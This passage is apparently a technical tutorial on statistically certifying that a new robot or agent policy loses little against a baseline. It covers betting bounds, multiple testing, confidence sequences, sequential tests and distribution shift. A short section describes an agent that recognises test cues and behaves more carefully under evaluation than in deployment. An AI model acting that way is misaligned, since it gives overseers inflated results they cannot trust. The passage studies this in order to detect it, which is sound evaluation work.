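STaR's larger bets make it more likely to reach the target early and stop. Some of the samples on which it stops early would have ended on the wrong side of the final test's cut-off. These samples use up part of the 5% allowance for false rejections but do little to help reject candidates that are false.

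The normal distribution only affects the size of the bets. The guarantee still holds for any bounded returns and any number of pairs, because the bets are based on past data and the wealth never becomes negative.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas tested 99% two-sided intervals on nine distributions, with sample sizes from 10 to a million. At a million observations, their new intervals were within 0.81% of the normal width on every distribution, whereas the STaR-Bets intervals levelled off at a greater width. The new intervals were often wider than Gaffke's in small samples and almost the same width in large ones on six of the distributions. They were generally narrower than Gaffke's on the other three, which have low variance and most resemble the case where two controllers usually agree.

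The paper calls its intervals the tightest to date, but that claim rests on a version that draws one random number to lower the required wealth. In simulations, that version was narrower than Gaffke's interval at most sample sizes, though the random draw means the same rollouts could pass or fail by chance. There is no theorem that the method is always narrower at a given sample size.

They also adapt the method to draws without replacement from a fixed list, which suits claims about a standard set of test items. If the evaluator tests 1,000 of 2,000 listed items, only the untested half remains uncertain, and the standard error is about 29% smaller than for 1,000 draws from an unlimited supply.

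### How the range term ruins small samples

The range term dominates the empirical Bernstein bound when there are few rollouts and becomes negligible when there are many. The table uses the same rates as before, with only the network failing on 2% of orders and only the baseline failing on 1%.

| Pairs | Variance term | Range term | Empirical Bernstein U | Clopper-Pearson U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
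| 100 | 0.047 | 0.174 | 0.231 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

With 100 pairs, the range term makes up three quarters of the empirical Bernstein bound. With fewer than about 75 pairs at these rates, even the paired Hoeffding bound is smaller.

Wu and colleagues report an extreme case. In 25 paired training runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a change raised accuracy by 2.35 percentage points on average, but the empirical Bernstein lower bound on the gain was −79.66 points. They now treat this result as historical and have not rechecked how the bound was constructed. Its size is plausible, though, because a difference in accuracy can range from −100 to 100 points, which makes the range term alone about 72 points for 25 pairs at δ = 0.05. Reducing that term to the size of the observed gain would take over 700 pairs.

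A better formula would not have certified a gain in this experiment. Even if all 25 gains had been exactly 2.35 points, the sample could have missed a rare run that loses 100 points, so no distribution-free lower bound could be above about −9. Certifying any gain would take at least 129 runs that each gained 2.35 points.

The image-by-image comparison had far more data because Wu and colleagues froze one trained model and scored it on 25,000 draws, which took about 31 seconds. For the adopted update, the empirical Bernstein half-width at δ = 0.05 is about 0.8 points, of which the range term contributes less than 0.1. The resulting claim is narrower because it covers only that model on that pool of images, whereas the 25 runs concerned the training method.

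Turning the return into a yes-or-no outcome can also make a small sample useful. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) selects recorded robot trajectories for a new policy to imitate, and aims to certify with 90% confidence that at most a quarter of them exceeded a cost budget. An exact test needs only 200 labels, each recording whether one trajectory exceeded the budget. The strictest selection, the top 15% by estimated safety, contains about 30 of the labeled trajectories and qualifies if no more than about 4 of them are over budget. Even so, the procedure issued certificates on only 4 of 15 tasks.

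That certificate covers the training data. Haroon and Fleming report the cost of the trained policy but don't bound it, and a bound on its expected cost would require far more data. Suppose an episode's cost can range from 0 to 1,000 and the budget is 20. At δ = 0.05, the range term is 87 after 100 episodes and 4.3 after 2,000. Even if all 100 episodes had zero cost, the best possible bound would be 29.5, which is over the budget.

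### Choosing the bound before the test

The right bound depends on the kind of data the evaluator expects.

| Data | Suitable bound |
|---|---|
| Separate batches, returns with many possible values | Hoeffding's inequality for the difference |
| Separate batches, 0-or-1 returns | Clopper-Pearson limits on each success rate, at δ/2 each |
| Independent pairs, 0-or-1 returns | Gaffke's bound, or Clopper-Pearson limits on the two kinds of disagreement if a simpler calculation matters more |
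| Independent pairs or cluster averages with many possible values | Gaffke's bound or Gaussian-efficient betting |
| Pairs that depend on earlier results but keep the right mean | A betting bound |
| Thousands of pairs with low variance, and a need for a short formula | Empirical Bernstein |

For the 1,000 warehouse pairs, the guaranteed bounds range from 0.020 to 0.087. Each is valid if the evaluator chose it before the test. If the evaluator computes five bounds and reports the smallest, the failure probability could be as high as 25%. It is usually much lower because the bounds use the same data and tend to fail together, but the evaluator can't say how much lower.

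A pilot on separate orders can show how often the controllers disagree and which bound is likely to be tightest. An evaluator who still can't decide between two bounds can compute both at δ/2 and report the smaller. On the warehouse data, halving δ raises Gaffke's bound only from 0.020 to 0.022.

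## Testing several policies or stopping early

So far the evaluator has tested one network once, on a number of rollouts fixed in advance. In practice, an engineer may test 20 versions of the network to choose from, and may want to stop testing as soon as the answer looks clear. Either practice can raise the rate of false certificates far above 5% unless the evaluator adjusts the bound for it.

### Why the best score is too high

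Suppose 20 networks are equally good, and each observed success rate has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The winner looks about 0.056 better than it is, which exceeds the tolerance. For counts out of 100 orders at a true rate of 90%, the exact figure is 0.052.

Testing many networks also raises the chance of a false certificate. The last column of the table covers the case where every network loses slightly more than the tolerance and each bound fails independently exactly 5% of the time.

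| Equally good networks | Average overstatement of the best score | Chance of at least one false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.017 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.035 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.056 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.075 | 99% |

Running each network on four times as many orders halves the overstatement but doesn't change the last column. The overstatement is smaller if the networks really differ, because the best network then gets the top score more often.

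### Certify the winner or certify every candidate

One remedy is to choose the policy using one set of rollouts and certify it on another. The second set wasn't used to choose the policy, so the ordinary bound applies with the full δ of 0.05.

The alternative is to bound the loss of all M candidates, each with a failure probability of δ/M. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Therefore

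P(U_j < L_j for at least one candidate j) ≤ M × δ/M = δ

All M bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%, so the warehouse can use any criterion to choose among the candidates that pass. The union bound doesn't require independence, so all the candidates can use the same orders and the same batch of baseline rollouts.

Hoeffding's half-width is proportional to √ln(1/δ). With M = 25 candidates, each bound gets a failure probability of 0.002, which makes the half-width 44% larger than for a single candidate. Keeping the half-width at 0.05 takes 2,486 rollouts of each policy instead of 1,199. With 1,000 candidates and the same number of rollouts, the half-width would be only 82% larger than for a single candidate.

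Certifying 25 networks this way takes about 64,600 rollouts, including the baseline's, mainly because every candidate has to complete the full test. Screening each network on 200 orders and then certifying only the winner takes about 7,400. But if the winner fails, the warehouse has no certified network, and it can test the runner-up only with a share of δ that it set aside beforehand. As a compromise, the warehouse can screen every network and certify a shortlist. With three finalists, the half-width grows by only 17%.

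### Twenty-five candidates, 3,000 fresh scenarios each

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses a shortlist of this kind. The aim is to find how little the robots in a simulated warehouse team can tell each other and still finish their tasks. Each robot follows a fixed behaviour tree, a branching set of rules that picks its next action. An episode's return is 1 if the team completes every task in time and 0 otherwise.

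The baseline policy broadcasts everything each robot knows at every time step. A candidate policy combines one of eight rules about what to send with a gate q, the probability that an eligible message goes out. The tolerance was 0.05, which the researchers describe as a design choice. They searched for cheap candidates in three exploratory stages:

1. They tried all eight rules at 21 gate values, with 300 episodes each.
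2. They tried the more promising rules at 101 gate values, with 400 episodes each.
3. They tried 30 more gate values around up to three promising regions for each remaining rule, with 1,000 episodes each.

They then fixed a list of 25 candidates across four operating conditions before looking at any confirmation results. For each condition, they included the leading candidate from the search, an alternative that sends fewer messages and some settings that send more. Each candidate ran on 3,000 new scenarios and was compared with the baseline on the same scenarios. Confirmation used only about 87,000 of the study's 2.1 million main episodes. The researchers could search for as long and as opportunistically as they liked, because none of the results from the search were used to compute the bounds.

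For each of the 25 candidates, the study computed Clopper-Pearson limits on the two kinds of disagreement. Each of the 50 limits had a failure probability of 0.05/50 = 0.001, so the resulting 25 lower bounds on V_d − V_b all hold together with probability at least 95%. A candidate passes if its lower bound is at least −0.05, which is equivalent to requiring that the loss bound U be at most 0.05.

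| Condition | Cheapest candidate that passed | Observed loss | Study's lower bound | U | Traffic, as a share of the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 4 robots | Completions and claims, q = 1 | 0.019 | −0.0395 | 0.0395 | 1.1% |
| One eligible robot per task | No messages | 0 | −0.0023 | 0.0023 | 0% |
| 10% of messages lost | Rich status reports, q = 0.4989 | 0.029 | −0.0461 | 0.0461 | 9.9% |
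| Scaled, 8 robots | Completions and claims, q = 0.9922 | 0.028 | −0.0438 | 0.0438 | 0.5% |

In the scaled condition, the search had selected a gate of 0.9422. On fresh scenarios this setting had an observed loss of 0.044 and a lower bound of −0.0621, so U was 0.0621 and it failed. The challenger that sends fewer messages also failed. The setting that passed, q = 0.9922, was one of the extra settings that send more messages. If the researchers had tested only the setting the search selected, they would have had no certified setting to report for this condition.

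The favourite setting would have failed even without the correction for 25 candidates. The published success rates imply that testing it alone, with the full 5%, would have given a U between about 0.052 and 0.056. The failure doesn't show that the setting is inadequate, since its observed loss was below the tolerance.

Hoeffding's inequality would have been useless here. For 3,000 pairs and a failure probability of 0.002, the paired half-width is

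√(2 ln(500)/3,000) ≈ 0.064

This is above 0.05 even before adding any observed loss, so a candidate could have passed only by beating the baseline. Certifying the scaled candidate at its observed loss would have taken about 25,000 pairs.

The certificates apply only to the exact mechanism the researchers tested. When they replaced the gate with a budget that delays messages until a robot has saved enough credit, average traffic in the scaled condition fell by only 10% to 23%, but the success rate dropped to between 2% and 11%.

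### Why repeated checks raise the error rate

An evaluator who computes U after every hundred pairs and stops at the first pass is also choosing the best of several results, even though they all concern one network. If the true loss is just above the tolerance and the evaluator uses a 95% bound based on the normal approximation, the chance of a false certificate is about 13% with five evenly spaced checks and about 17% with ten.

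The chance that the bound fails at least once keeps growing as checks are added. The half-width of a fixed-sample bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but if the differences vary at all, the error in the average will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√n. If the test never ends, even Hoeffding's U will therefore almost surely fall below the true loss at some point.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) showed this problem for robot tests in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* They simulated pairs of equally good policies and repeated Barnard's test, a standard fixed-sample comparison of two success rates, as results came in, up to 500 trials. The false positive rate exceeded the nominal 5%.

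An evaluator can plan ten checks in advance and give each a failure probability of δ/10. The union bound applies just as it does to ten candidates, and Hoeffding's half-width grows by 33%. Checking after every pair requires a different kind of bound.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new observation. As Kuchibhotla and Zheng define it, all the intervals contain the true mean at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ. A certificate needs only the upper ends:

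P(L ≤ U_n for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ

A fixed-sample bound holds with the chosen probability at one value of n. A confidence sequence gives upper bounds U_n on the value loss that, with the chosen probability, hold simultaneously for every n. The evaluator can therefore check the result after each pair of rollouts, stop for any reason, and continue past the planned end if the result is close. Because the bounds hold simultaneously, the smallest U_n so far is also a valid bound.

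Dividing δ among all sample sizes gives one such sequence. For example, sample size n can get a share of δ/(n(n + 1)), since these shares add up to δ. But this wastes most of δ on sample sizes that hardly differ, and at 1,000 pairs the paired Hoeffding half-width rises from 0.077 to 0.183. Kuchibhotla and Zheng instead use "stitching", which gives each block of sample sizes a single share. They combine it with a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's, and in their experiments this needed about half as many samples as older sequences.

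### Ville's inequality

Betting bounds give a confidence sequence without any splitting. As before, wealth W starts at 1 and each pair multiplies it by 1 + λ(m − D), which doesn't raise it on average if the true loss is at least m. The fixed-sample version used Markov's inequality to limit the chance that wealth ends at 1/δ or more. Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever gets there:

P(W_n ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ

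The proof needs only Markov's inequality and a change of strategy.

1. Choose any number of pairs n. Suppose the evaluator bets as before but stops betting for good once wealth reaches 1/δ.
2. These bets still depend only on the past, so the expected wealth after n pairs is still at most 1.
3. By Markov's inequality, this cautious evaluator finishes with at least 1/δ with probability at most δ.
4. That happens exactly when the original wealth reaches 1/δ at some point during the first n pairs, so this event also has a probability of at most δ.
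5. The same limit holds for every n, so it also holds for a test that never ends.

Every game uses the same bets, and U_n is the smallest m whose game has reached a wealth of 1/δ so far. As in the fixed-sample version, U_n can fall below the true loss L only if the game for L has reached 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most δ.

### The stopping rule for a loss of at most ε

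The certificate itself needs only the game for m = ε. The rule is:

- Before each pair, choose a bet λ between 0 and 1/(R − ε), using only earlier results.
- After the pair, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(ε − D).
- If the wealth is at least 1/δ, stop and issue the certificate.
- Otherwise continue, or give up at any time without a certificate.

In the warehouse, the threshold is 20. With λ = 1/2, a pair with the same result multiplies the wealth by 1.025. A pair in which only the baseline fails multiplies it by 1.525. A pair in which only the network fails multiplies it by 0.525, which cancels the gain from about 26 pairs with the same result.

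If the controllers always agree, the network passes after 122 pairs. If the network alone fails on 2% of orders and the baseline alone on 1%, as in the earlier example, it passes after about 200 pairs on average. With the largest allowed bet, the network would pass after 59 agreeing pairs, the smallest number that any valid method could accept, but one failure by the network alone would leave no wealth to bet with.

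A test that stops early usually stops after a streak of lucky rollouts, so the average loss at that point tends to understate the network's true loss. The evaluator should report the bound and not present the observed loss as an unbiased estimate.

### STEP and N-SCORE

Robot trials are slow, often because someone has to reset the scene by hand, so stopping early saves a lot of work. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues developed a method called STEP for trials that end in success or failure. The evaluator fixes a maximum number of trials, N_max, and a computer works out the stopping rule in advance. For each number of trials up to N_max, it calculates how likely each pair of success counts is if the two policies are equally good. It then marks as many pairs as possible as "stop, the new policy is better", while keeping the total probability of a false win within a limit that rises by the same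 amount with each trial and reaches 5% at N_max.

On a real robot that folds towels, a later version of a policy succeeded in 92% of 50 trials and an earlier version in 56%. STEP would have detected the improvement after 19 trials of each with N_max = 50, and after 23 with N_max = 500, so the larger maximum added only four trials of each. Two policies that put a carrot on a plate had closer success rates, 68% and 76% of 100 trials, and STEP reached no decision. The researchers calculated that detecting a gap of this size requires an N_max of about 500.

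They also compared two policies on three simulated tasks, with up to 500 rollouts of each policy per task.

| Task | Success rates | STEP's stopping point, rollouts of each policy |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 8.4% and 38.6% | 36 |
| Eggplant in basket | 40.0% and 56.4% | 131 |
| Stack cubes | 0.0% and 3.0% | 225 |

STEP needed a total of 392 rollouts of each policy instead of 1,500. Two older sequential methods needed 554 and 578, so STEP used 29% and 32% fewer.

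Each task's test had an error limit of 1%, and the researchers used the union bound to get a limit of 3% for the combined claim that one policy is better on all three tasks. A 1% limit also holds. If the combined claim is false, the policy is no better on at least one task, so the claim can pass only if the test on that task makes an error, which has a probability of at most 1%. Similarly, certifying that the network stays within the tolerance on every type of item doesn't require splitting δ across the types, but certifying whichever types pass does.

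In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) introduced N-SCORE, which works for any return within known limits. It is the betting game with m = 0, stopped when wealth reaches 1/δ or the trials run out. Each bet is based on an estimate of both return distributions from earlier trials. The researchers replayed data from a large robot study with five simulated and five real-robot tasks. The fixed plans were 200 rollouts of each policy per simulated task and 50 per real-robot task.

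| | Fixed plan | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, total rollouts | 2,000 | 1,280 | 1,488 | 598 |
| Real robots, total rollouts | 500 | 376 | 388 | 286 |

The headline saving of 70% comes from scoring with partial credit, where a policy earns a share of the score for each subtask. Partial credit changes the return, so the test supports a different claim. A robot arm that lifts more items and then drops them can gain partial credit while completing fewer orders. With success or failure as the return, N-SCORE saves 26% in simulation and 22% on real robots.

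N-SCORE also separated four robot policies from RoboArena, a public benchmark, with the error limit split across the comparisons. It needed 1,419 trials in total, compared with 1,881 for Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method, which still couldn't separate two of the policies.

Ville's inequality limits the probability that the test declares a policy better when it is not. A theorem in *Beyond Binary Success* misstates this guarantee as a limit on the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test declared it better. That probability can be far higher when most candidates are bad, as in the example where 36% of certificates were false.

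### Changing the question from "better" to "close enough"

Both methods test whether the new policy is better, so a network that is slightly worse but needs much less compute would usually fail. Adding ε to the new policy's observed gain in each pair lets N-SCORE test whether the policy loses less than ε. N-SCORE then becomes the stopping rule above, with the same proof and a slightly higher limit on the bets.

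Adapting STEP to allow a tolerance ε takes more work. Its hardest cases are currently policies with equal success rates. With a tolerance, they would be policies whose success rates differ by exactly ε, so the whole table of stopping points has to be recomputed. The current calculation also relies on symmetry between the two policies, which a tolerance removes, and someone would have to check that the calculation still covers the worst case.

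Stopping early may not save as many rollouts here either. STEP stopped early mainly when the gap was 30 points or more. When a network is exactly as good as the baseline, a test with a five-point tolerance has to detect a difference of only five points. Running both policies on the same orders and pairing the results would help, but STEP can't use the pairing because it keeps only each policy's total successes.

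### When small losses add up

A warehouse that replaces its controller every month faces another problem. Each certificate compares a new network with the one it replaces, so after k replacements the total loss is

V_0 − V_k = (V_0 − V_1) + (V_1 − V_2) + … + (V_(k−1) − V_k) ≤ kε

Twelve certificates at a tolerance of 0.05 can all be true while the success rate falls from 92% to 32%. Such a fall is unlikely to happen by chance, because networks whose loss is close to the tolerance rarely pass. But if the engineer makes the network a little smaller each month and loses 0.02 each time, the success rate falls by 0.24 in a year.

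Self-modifying agents make such replacements far more often than a warehouse would. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied small language models that repeatedly revise their own instructions. The common rule is to keep any change that raises the score on a small, reused set of questions. With a set of 40 questions and no real improvement available, agents following this rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these changes brought no gain on a separate set of 120 questions, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 points.

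PACE replaces that rule with a betting test of whether the change helps, and it adopted almost no changes in the same setting. Its 5% limit applies to each proposed change separately, so PACE could still adopt about five of 100 useless proposals. PACE also draws its test questions from the reused set, and ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as something to measure rather than something the theorem covers.

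*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) lists three remedies for accumulated losses, none of which its experiments test: comparing every release with a fixed reference, keeping a cumulative tolerance budget, or specifying a target for the sequence of releases. For a cumulative budget, the warehouse would set a tolerance for the total loss and keep a running sum of the U's of all adopted networks. Cai and colleagues prove that, for agents that must improve at each step, the guaranteed gains add up even if later changes depend on earlier ones. The corresponding result for losses is that V_0 − V_k is at most the sum of the U's, provided all the bounds hold. This sum grows quickly because it includes the statistical margin of every test. Twelve identical networks with a U of 0.02 each would use up 0.24 of the tolerance.

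With a fixed reference, the warehouse keeps the original baseline and compares every new network with it directly, so one margin limits the total loss across all updates. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes two comparisons for each update. The update must beat the current version on at least one main objective and stay within a tolerance of a fixed reference on every ability the operator wants to protect. If the operator later replaces the reference, a "bridge test" compares the new reference with the old one, and the allowed losses add up across successive references. Nobody has yet tried the scheme on a real agent.

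Comparing each new version with the original baseline doesn't protect later improvements. If the controller improves from 92% to 97% and then falls to 88%, it is still within 0.05 of the original. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of decline in coding agents that collect written lessons over about 1,000 tasks. Across 12 runs, the final version was on average 6.1 points below the best earlier one. When the agents kept only lessons that raised the score on 50 validation tasks by at least 2 points, the average decline was 1.5 points.

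A bound on this decline must account for selection, since the best earlier version is the one with the highest of many scores. The two-point requirement helps by limiting the number of versions, because a score that can't exceed 100% can rise by two points at most 50 times. On 100 unused tasks, Li and colleagues calculate a margin of 6.5 points for the decline, compared with 4.8 for the gain over the original agent. Both figures assume a limit on the variance, so they are not distribution-free.

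### Sharing δ over a system's lifetime

Even with a fixed baseline, each test can produce a false certificate, and across 12 independent tests at δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one can reach 46%. If the warehouse knows it will test 12 networks, it can run each test at δ/12. If it doesn't know how many it will test, it needs to give each test a share of δ so that the shares never add up to more than δ. Wu and colleagues use this kind of error budget to limit the chance that a self-improving system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement.

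*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives a convenient formula. It deals with AI systems that run statistical tests, and limits the chance of ever deploying a version with too many false positives. A part δ_0 of the failure probability is reserved for the reference version, and update number r gets

δ_r = 6(δ − δ_0)/(π²r²)

These shares add up to δ − δ_0, because the sum of 1/r² over all r is π²/6. In the warehouse, r must count every network the evaluator tests, including those that fail.

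The warehouse could use half of its 5% failure probability for an upper limit on the original controller's value, which it needs to compute only once as long as the orders and the surroundings stay the same. Each new network then needs only a lower limit on its own value, with a failure probability of 0.015 for the first network and about 0.0001 for the twelfth. With Hoeffding's inequality and the same half-width, the twelfth network needs 2.2 times as many rollouts as the first, and the hundredth needs 3.2 times as many.

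## What a valid certificate does not cover

A warehouse can switch policies on the basis of a correct certificate and still end up worse off, because the loss bound U limits only the average loss, as measured by the scoring rule, over episodes like those the evaluator sampled. Some of the gaps this leaves have a simple correction, while others need a separate test.

### When conditions change

Suppose the evaluator certifies the network in May, and in November the bins fill up with gift sets in shiny wrapping. The May result applies to November only if someone can bound how much the episodes have changed. A standard measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most τ, we can pair May episodes with November episodes so that all but a share τ of the pairs are identical.

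Within that share, the returns differ by at most R. Each policy's value therefore changes by at most Rτ. In the worst case the baseline gains that much and the deployed policy loses it, so

new loss ≤ L + 2Rτ ≤ U + 2Rτ

With R = 1, a shift of τ = 0.02 adds 0.04 to the bound. Gaffke's bound on the 1,000 warehouse pairs gave a U of 0.020, which becomes 0.060, so the certificate is lost. The network now needs a U of at most 0.01 to pass. More rollouts wouldn't help much, because if the network's true loss in May is more than 0.01, a valid bound gets that low at most 5% of the time.

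The correction is large because it covers the worst case, in which orders that only the network fails on replace orders that only the baseline fails on. It is smaller if the warehouse knows more about the change. If gift sets make up 2% of November's orders and the other 98% follow the old mix, the new loss is at most 0.98U + 0.02R. That is about 0.040 here, so the certificate still holds.

### Why τ is usually unknown

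The test rollouts all come from the test conditions, so they contain no information about how far away the live conditions are. Live data may not be enough to measure that distance either. Suppose a camera never produces exactly the same image twice, and a simulator draws from a fixed library of a billion images. The distance between these two sources is 1, the largest possible, because the simulator always produces an image from the library and the camera has probability 0 of doing so. But 1,000 draws from the library would almost never contain a repeat, so they could look just like camera images.

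Data can show that τ is large. If we mix test and live episodes in equal numbers, the best possible detector identifies the source of an episode with probability (1 + τ)/2. A detector that is right 60% of the time shows that τ is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. If a detector does no better than guessing, τ may still be large, because a better detector may exist. At τ = 0.02, even the best detector would be right only 51% of the time.

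An evaluator who can't bound τ can test under altered conditions instead. *CORE-RL* does this with nine combinations of noise in a policy's sensor readings and actions. It runs 10,000 episodes for each combination and splits the bounds' total failure probability among the nine. One policy, which steers a simulated robot to a goal, failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise, 3.0% with the strongest action noise, and 39% with a 5% noise level in the sensor readings. The bounds apply to the nine tested combinations, so the evaluator still needs to find out how noisy the real sensors are.

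The warehouse can keep checking the network after launch. Suppose the test gave a lower limit of 0.87 on the network's success rate, with a failure probability of 2.5%. If a batch of live orders later gives an upper limit below 0.87, also at 2.5%, then either conditions have changed or at least one of the limits was wrong. The probability of a wrong limit is at most 5%. This check can detect a harmful change only after some of the harm has happened.

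### Policies that recognise a test

A frozen policy can still behave differently in a test than in deployment, because its behaviour depends on what it observes. An agent built on a language model may detect that the customer names look invented or that the refunds go to a dummy account. If it acts more carefully when it detects such cues, its test returns will be higher than its returns in deployment.

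Suppose a new agent succeeds on 92% of requests that look like a test and on 70% of real ones, while the baseline succeeds on 92% of both. The agent's loss against the baseline is 0 in the test but 0.22 in use. More test rollouts would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. If every test episode contains a cue that real episodes lack, τ is 1 and the general correction is useless.

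The evaluator can use a smaller correction if the agent recognises at most a share q of test episodes and otherwise behaves as it would in use. Only the deployed policy's value is then in doubt, so the evaluator adds Rq to U. But q is hard to bound. Counting the episodes in which the agent writes that it is being tested may underestimate q, since the agent could react to a cue without mentioning it.

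The evaluator can also run the same requests with and without a suspected cue and compare the returns. This measures the effect of that cue but not of cues nobody thought of. Drawing the test from real requests and running it through the normal system is safer, because it leaves fewer differences between test and deployment that the policy could detect.

### New tasks

Suppose the arm's maker sells it to many warehouses with different goods, bins and lighting. A small average loss can hide a warehouse where the network hardly works. The average is 0.05 if every warehouse loses 0.05, but also if one warehouse in 20 loses 1 and the rest lose nothing.

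*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* addresses the next customer's question, which is how likely the policy is to work well enough in a warehouse that nobody has tested. The method has three steps:

1. Draw n tasks at random and run the policy m times on each.
2. For each task, compute a lower limit on the policy's value that fails with probability at most β.
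3. Count the tasks whose lower limit falls below a required value B, and use this count to bound the probability that a new task falls short.

The main difficulty is that the evaluator never sees the policy's true value on any task. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) gave guarantees for unseen tasks from the same distribution, but assumed that the value on each sampled task was known exactly. The newer method uses lower limits on these values and allows some of the limits to be wrong.

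The experiments covered a grid world, two simulated walking robots and a navigation task, with up to 200 tasks and 1,000 rollouts per task. The researchers set β to 0.0001 and the overall failure probability δ to 0.01, then compared the certified levels with estimates from 10 million trajectories per environment. The certified levels were never too high and were closest to the estimates where the policy met the requirement on most tasks.

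If the lower limits for all 200 tasks clear B, the paper's formula certifies that the policy meets the requirement on at least about 93% of tasks. A shorter argument gives a better figure. Call a task bad if the policy's true value on it is below B. On a bad task, the lower limit reaches B with probability at most β, so

P(lower limit below B) ≥ (1 − β) × P(bad task)

The evaluator can directly bound the fraction of tasks that fail the requirement by counting failures in a sample. If none of 200 sampled tasks fails, that fraction is at most 2.3% at δ = 0.01.

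By the same argument, β doesn't have to be tiny. With β = 0.05 the figure only falls to 97.6%, and each task needs far fewer rollouts. If every rollout succeeds and B is 0.9, 29 rollouts per task are enough, compared with 88 at β = 0.0001. The evaluator has to fix B and the number of rollouts in advance.

This guarantee bounds the share of tasks on which one policy reaches a threshold, whereas the usual certificate bounds the average difference between two policies. It doesn't limit how badly the policy does on the remaining 2.3% of tasks. It also has no baseline, though an evaluator could add one by computing a loss bound for each warehouse and counting how many of those bounds exceed 0.05.

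The paper distinguishes a guarantee of steady performance on a new task from a guarantee about the outcome of a single episode. A robot that slips now and then may still handle enough orders in a new warehouse, but in a medical decision even one failure may be unacceptable. The single-episode guarantee is simpler to compute, but the evaluator can use only one rollout from each sampled task, because rollouts from the same task aren't independent. Both guarantees require new tasks to come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, and the paper leaves distribution shift to future work.

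### Rare harm behind a good average

Averages can also hide rare disasters within a single task. Suppose the warehouse gives partial credit and the baseline scores 1 on every order. One network scores 0.95 on every order, while another scores 1 on 95% of orders and 0 on the other 5%, where it destroys the item. Both have a loss of 0.05, so the same certificate would be true for both.

The baseline's value limits how often this can happen. With returns between 0 and 1, a policy that scores 0 with probability p has a value of at most 1 − p. If its loss is at most ε, then

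p ≤ 1 − V_b + ε

If the baseline has a value of 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.05, a network within the tolerance can still score 0 on up to 15% of orders. Even a network with zero loss can score 0 on 10% of orders, because scoring 1 on the other 90% gives it the same value as a baseline that always scores 0.9.

The solution is to define the harmful event before the test and bound its probability separately. *CORE-RL* counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, and accepts the policy if the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the failure probability is at most 5%. The table shows four of its twelve results without noise, each from 10,000 episodes. PPO and TRPO are standard training methods, and "Lag" marks versions with a penalty for unsafe behaviour.

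| Environment and policy | Missed the goal | Exceeded the safety budget | Either failure | Upper limit on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, PPO | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% |
| Point robot, TRPO | 0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| Car, TRPO-Lag | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Ant, TRPO-Lag | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Only the fourth policy is accepted. The first two would pass any test that measured only task success. The third would pass separate 5% limits for missed goals and unsafe episodes, but it narrowly fails the combined limit because the two kinds of failure rarely happen together.

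Yes-or-no events are much easier to bound than rewards with a wide range. For a TRPO-Lag policy on the point robot, the observed mean reward was 21.7, but Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower limit of −278. The upper limit on the failure rate was 3.3%, close to the observed 2.9%.

In the warehouse, the evaluator can use the same 1,000 pairs for both claims and give each claim half of δ, or 0.025. Gaffke's bound on the loss is then 0.022, and if the network never crashed, the upper limit on its crash probability is 0.0037. Both limits hold together with probability at least 95%. If the warehouse only needs to decide whether the network passes both tests, each test can use the full 5%, as when a network has to pass on every type of item.

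A limit of 0.0037 crashes per order may still be too high. If a crash costs 5,000 dollars, that limit allows average damage of about 18 dollars per order, so the arm still needs a mechanical stop.

*CORE-RL* also calculates how many episodes are needed to certify a failure probability of at most 5% with 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. It suggests that evaluators could start with a small number and add episodes while certification still looks feasible. With an ordinary Clopper-Pearson limit, this repeated checking would invalidate the bound, which assumes a fixed sample size. If a policy fails slightly more than 5% of the time, an evaluator who checks at 45, 77 and 105 episodes would wrongly certify it in nearly 18% of tests, instead of at most 10%.

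### When the score is wrong

Suppose a sensor records a success whenever an item lands in the box, even if the network dropped it from too high and broke it. A certificate based on this sensor would correctly bound the loss in the number of items that land in the box, but it would not bound how many of them arrive broken.

If the scoring error has a known limit, the evaluator can correct for it. With returns of 0 or 1, only two kinds of mistake can hide a loss. Let f_d be the probability that a rollout of the deployed policy fails but scores 1, and m_b the probability that a rollout of the baseline succeeds but scores 0. Then

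true loss ≤ U + f_d + m_b

For other returns, if the average score of each policy is within e of the right value, the correction is 2e.

An audit can provide upper limits on f_d and m_b. Suppose staff inspect the items from 500 randomly chosen test rollouts of each controller and find no mistakes. If the evaluator allots a failure probability of 1.25% to each audit, f_d and m_b are each at most 0.0087. The remaining 2.5% goes to the loss bound, which is 0.022. The corrected bound is about 0.039, which is within the tolerance.

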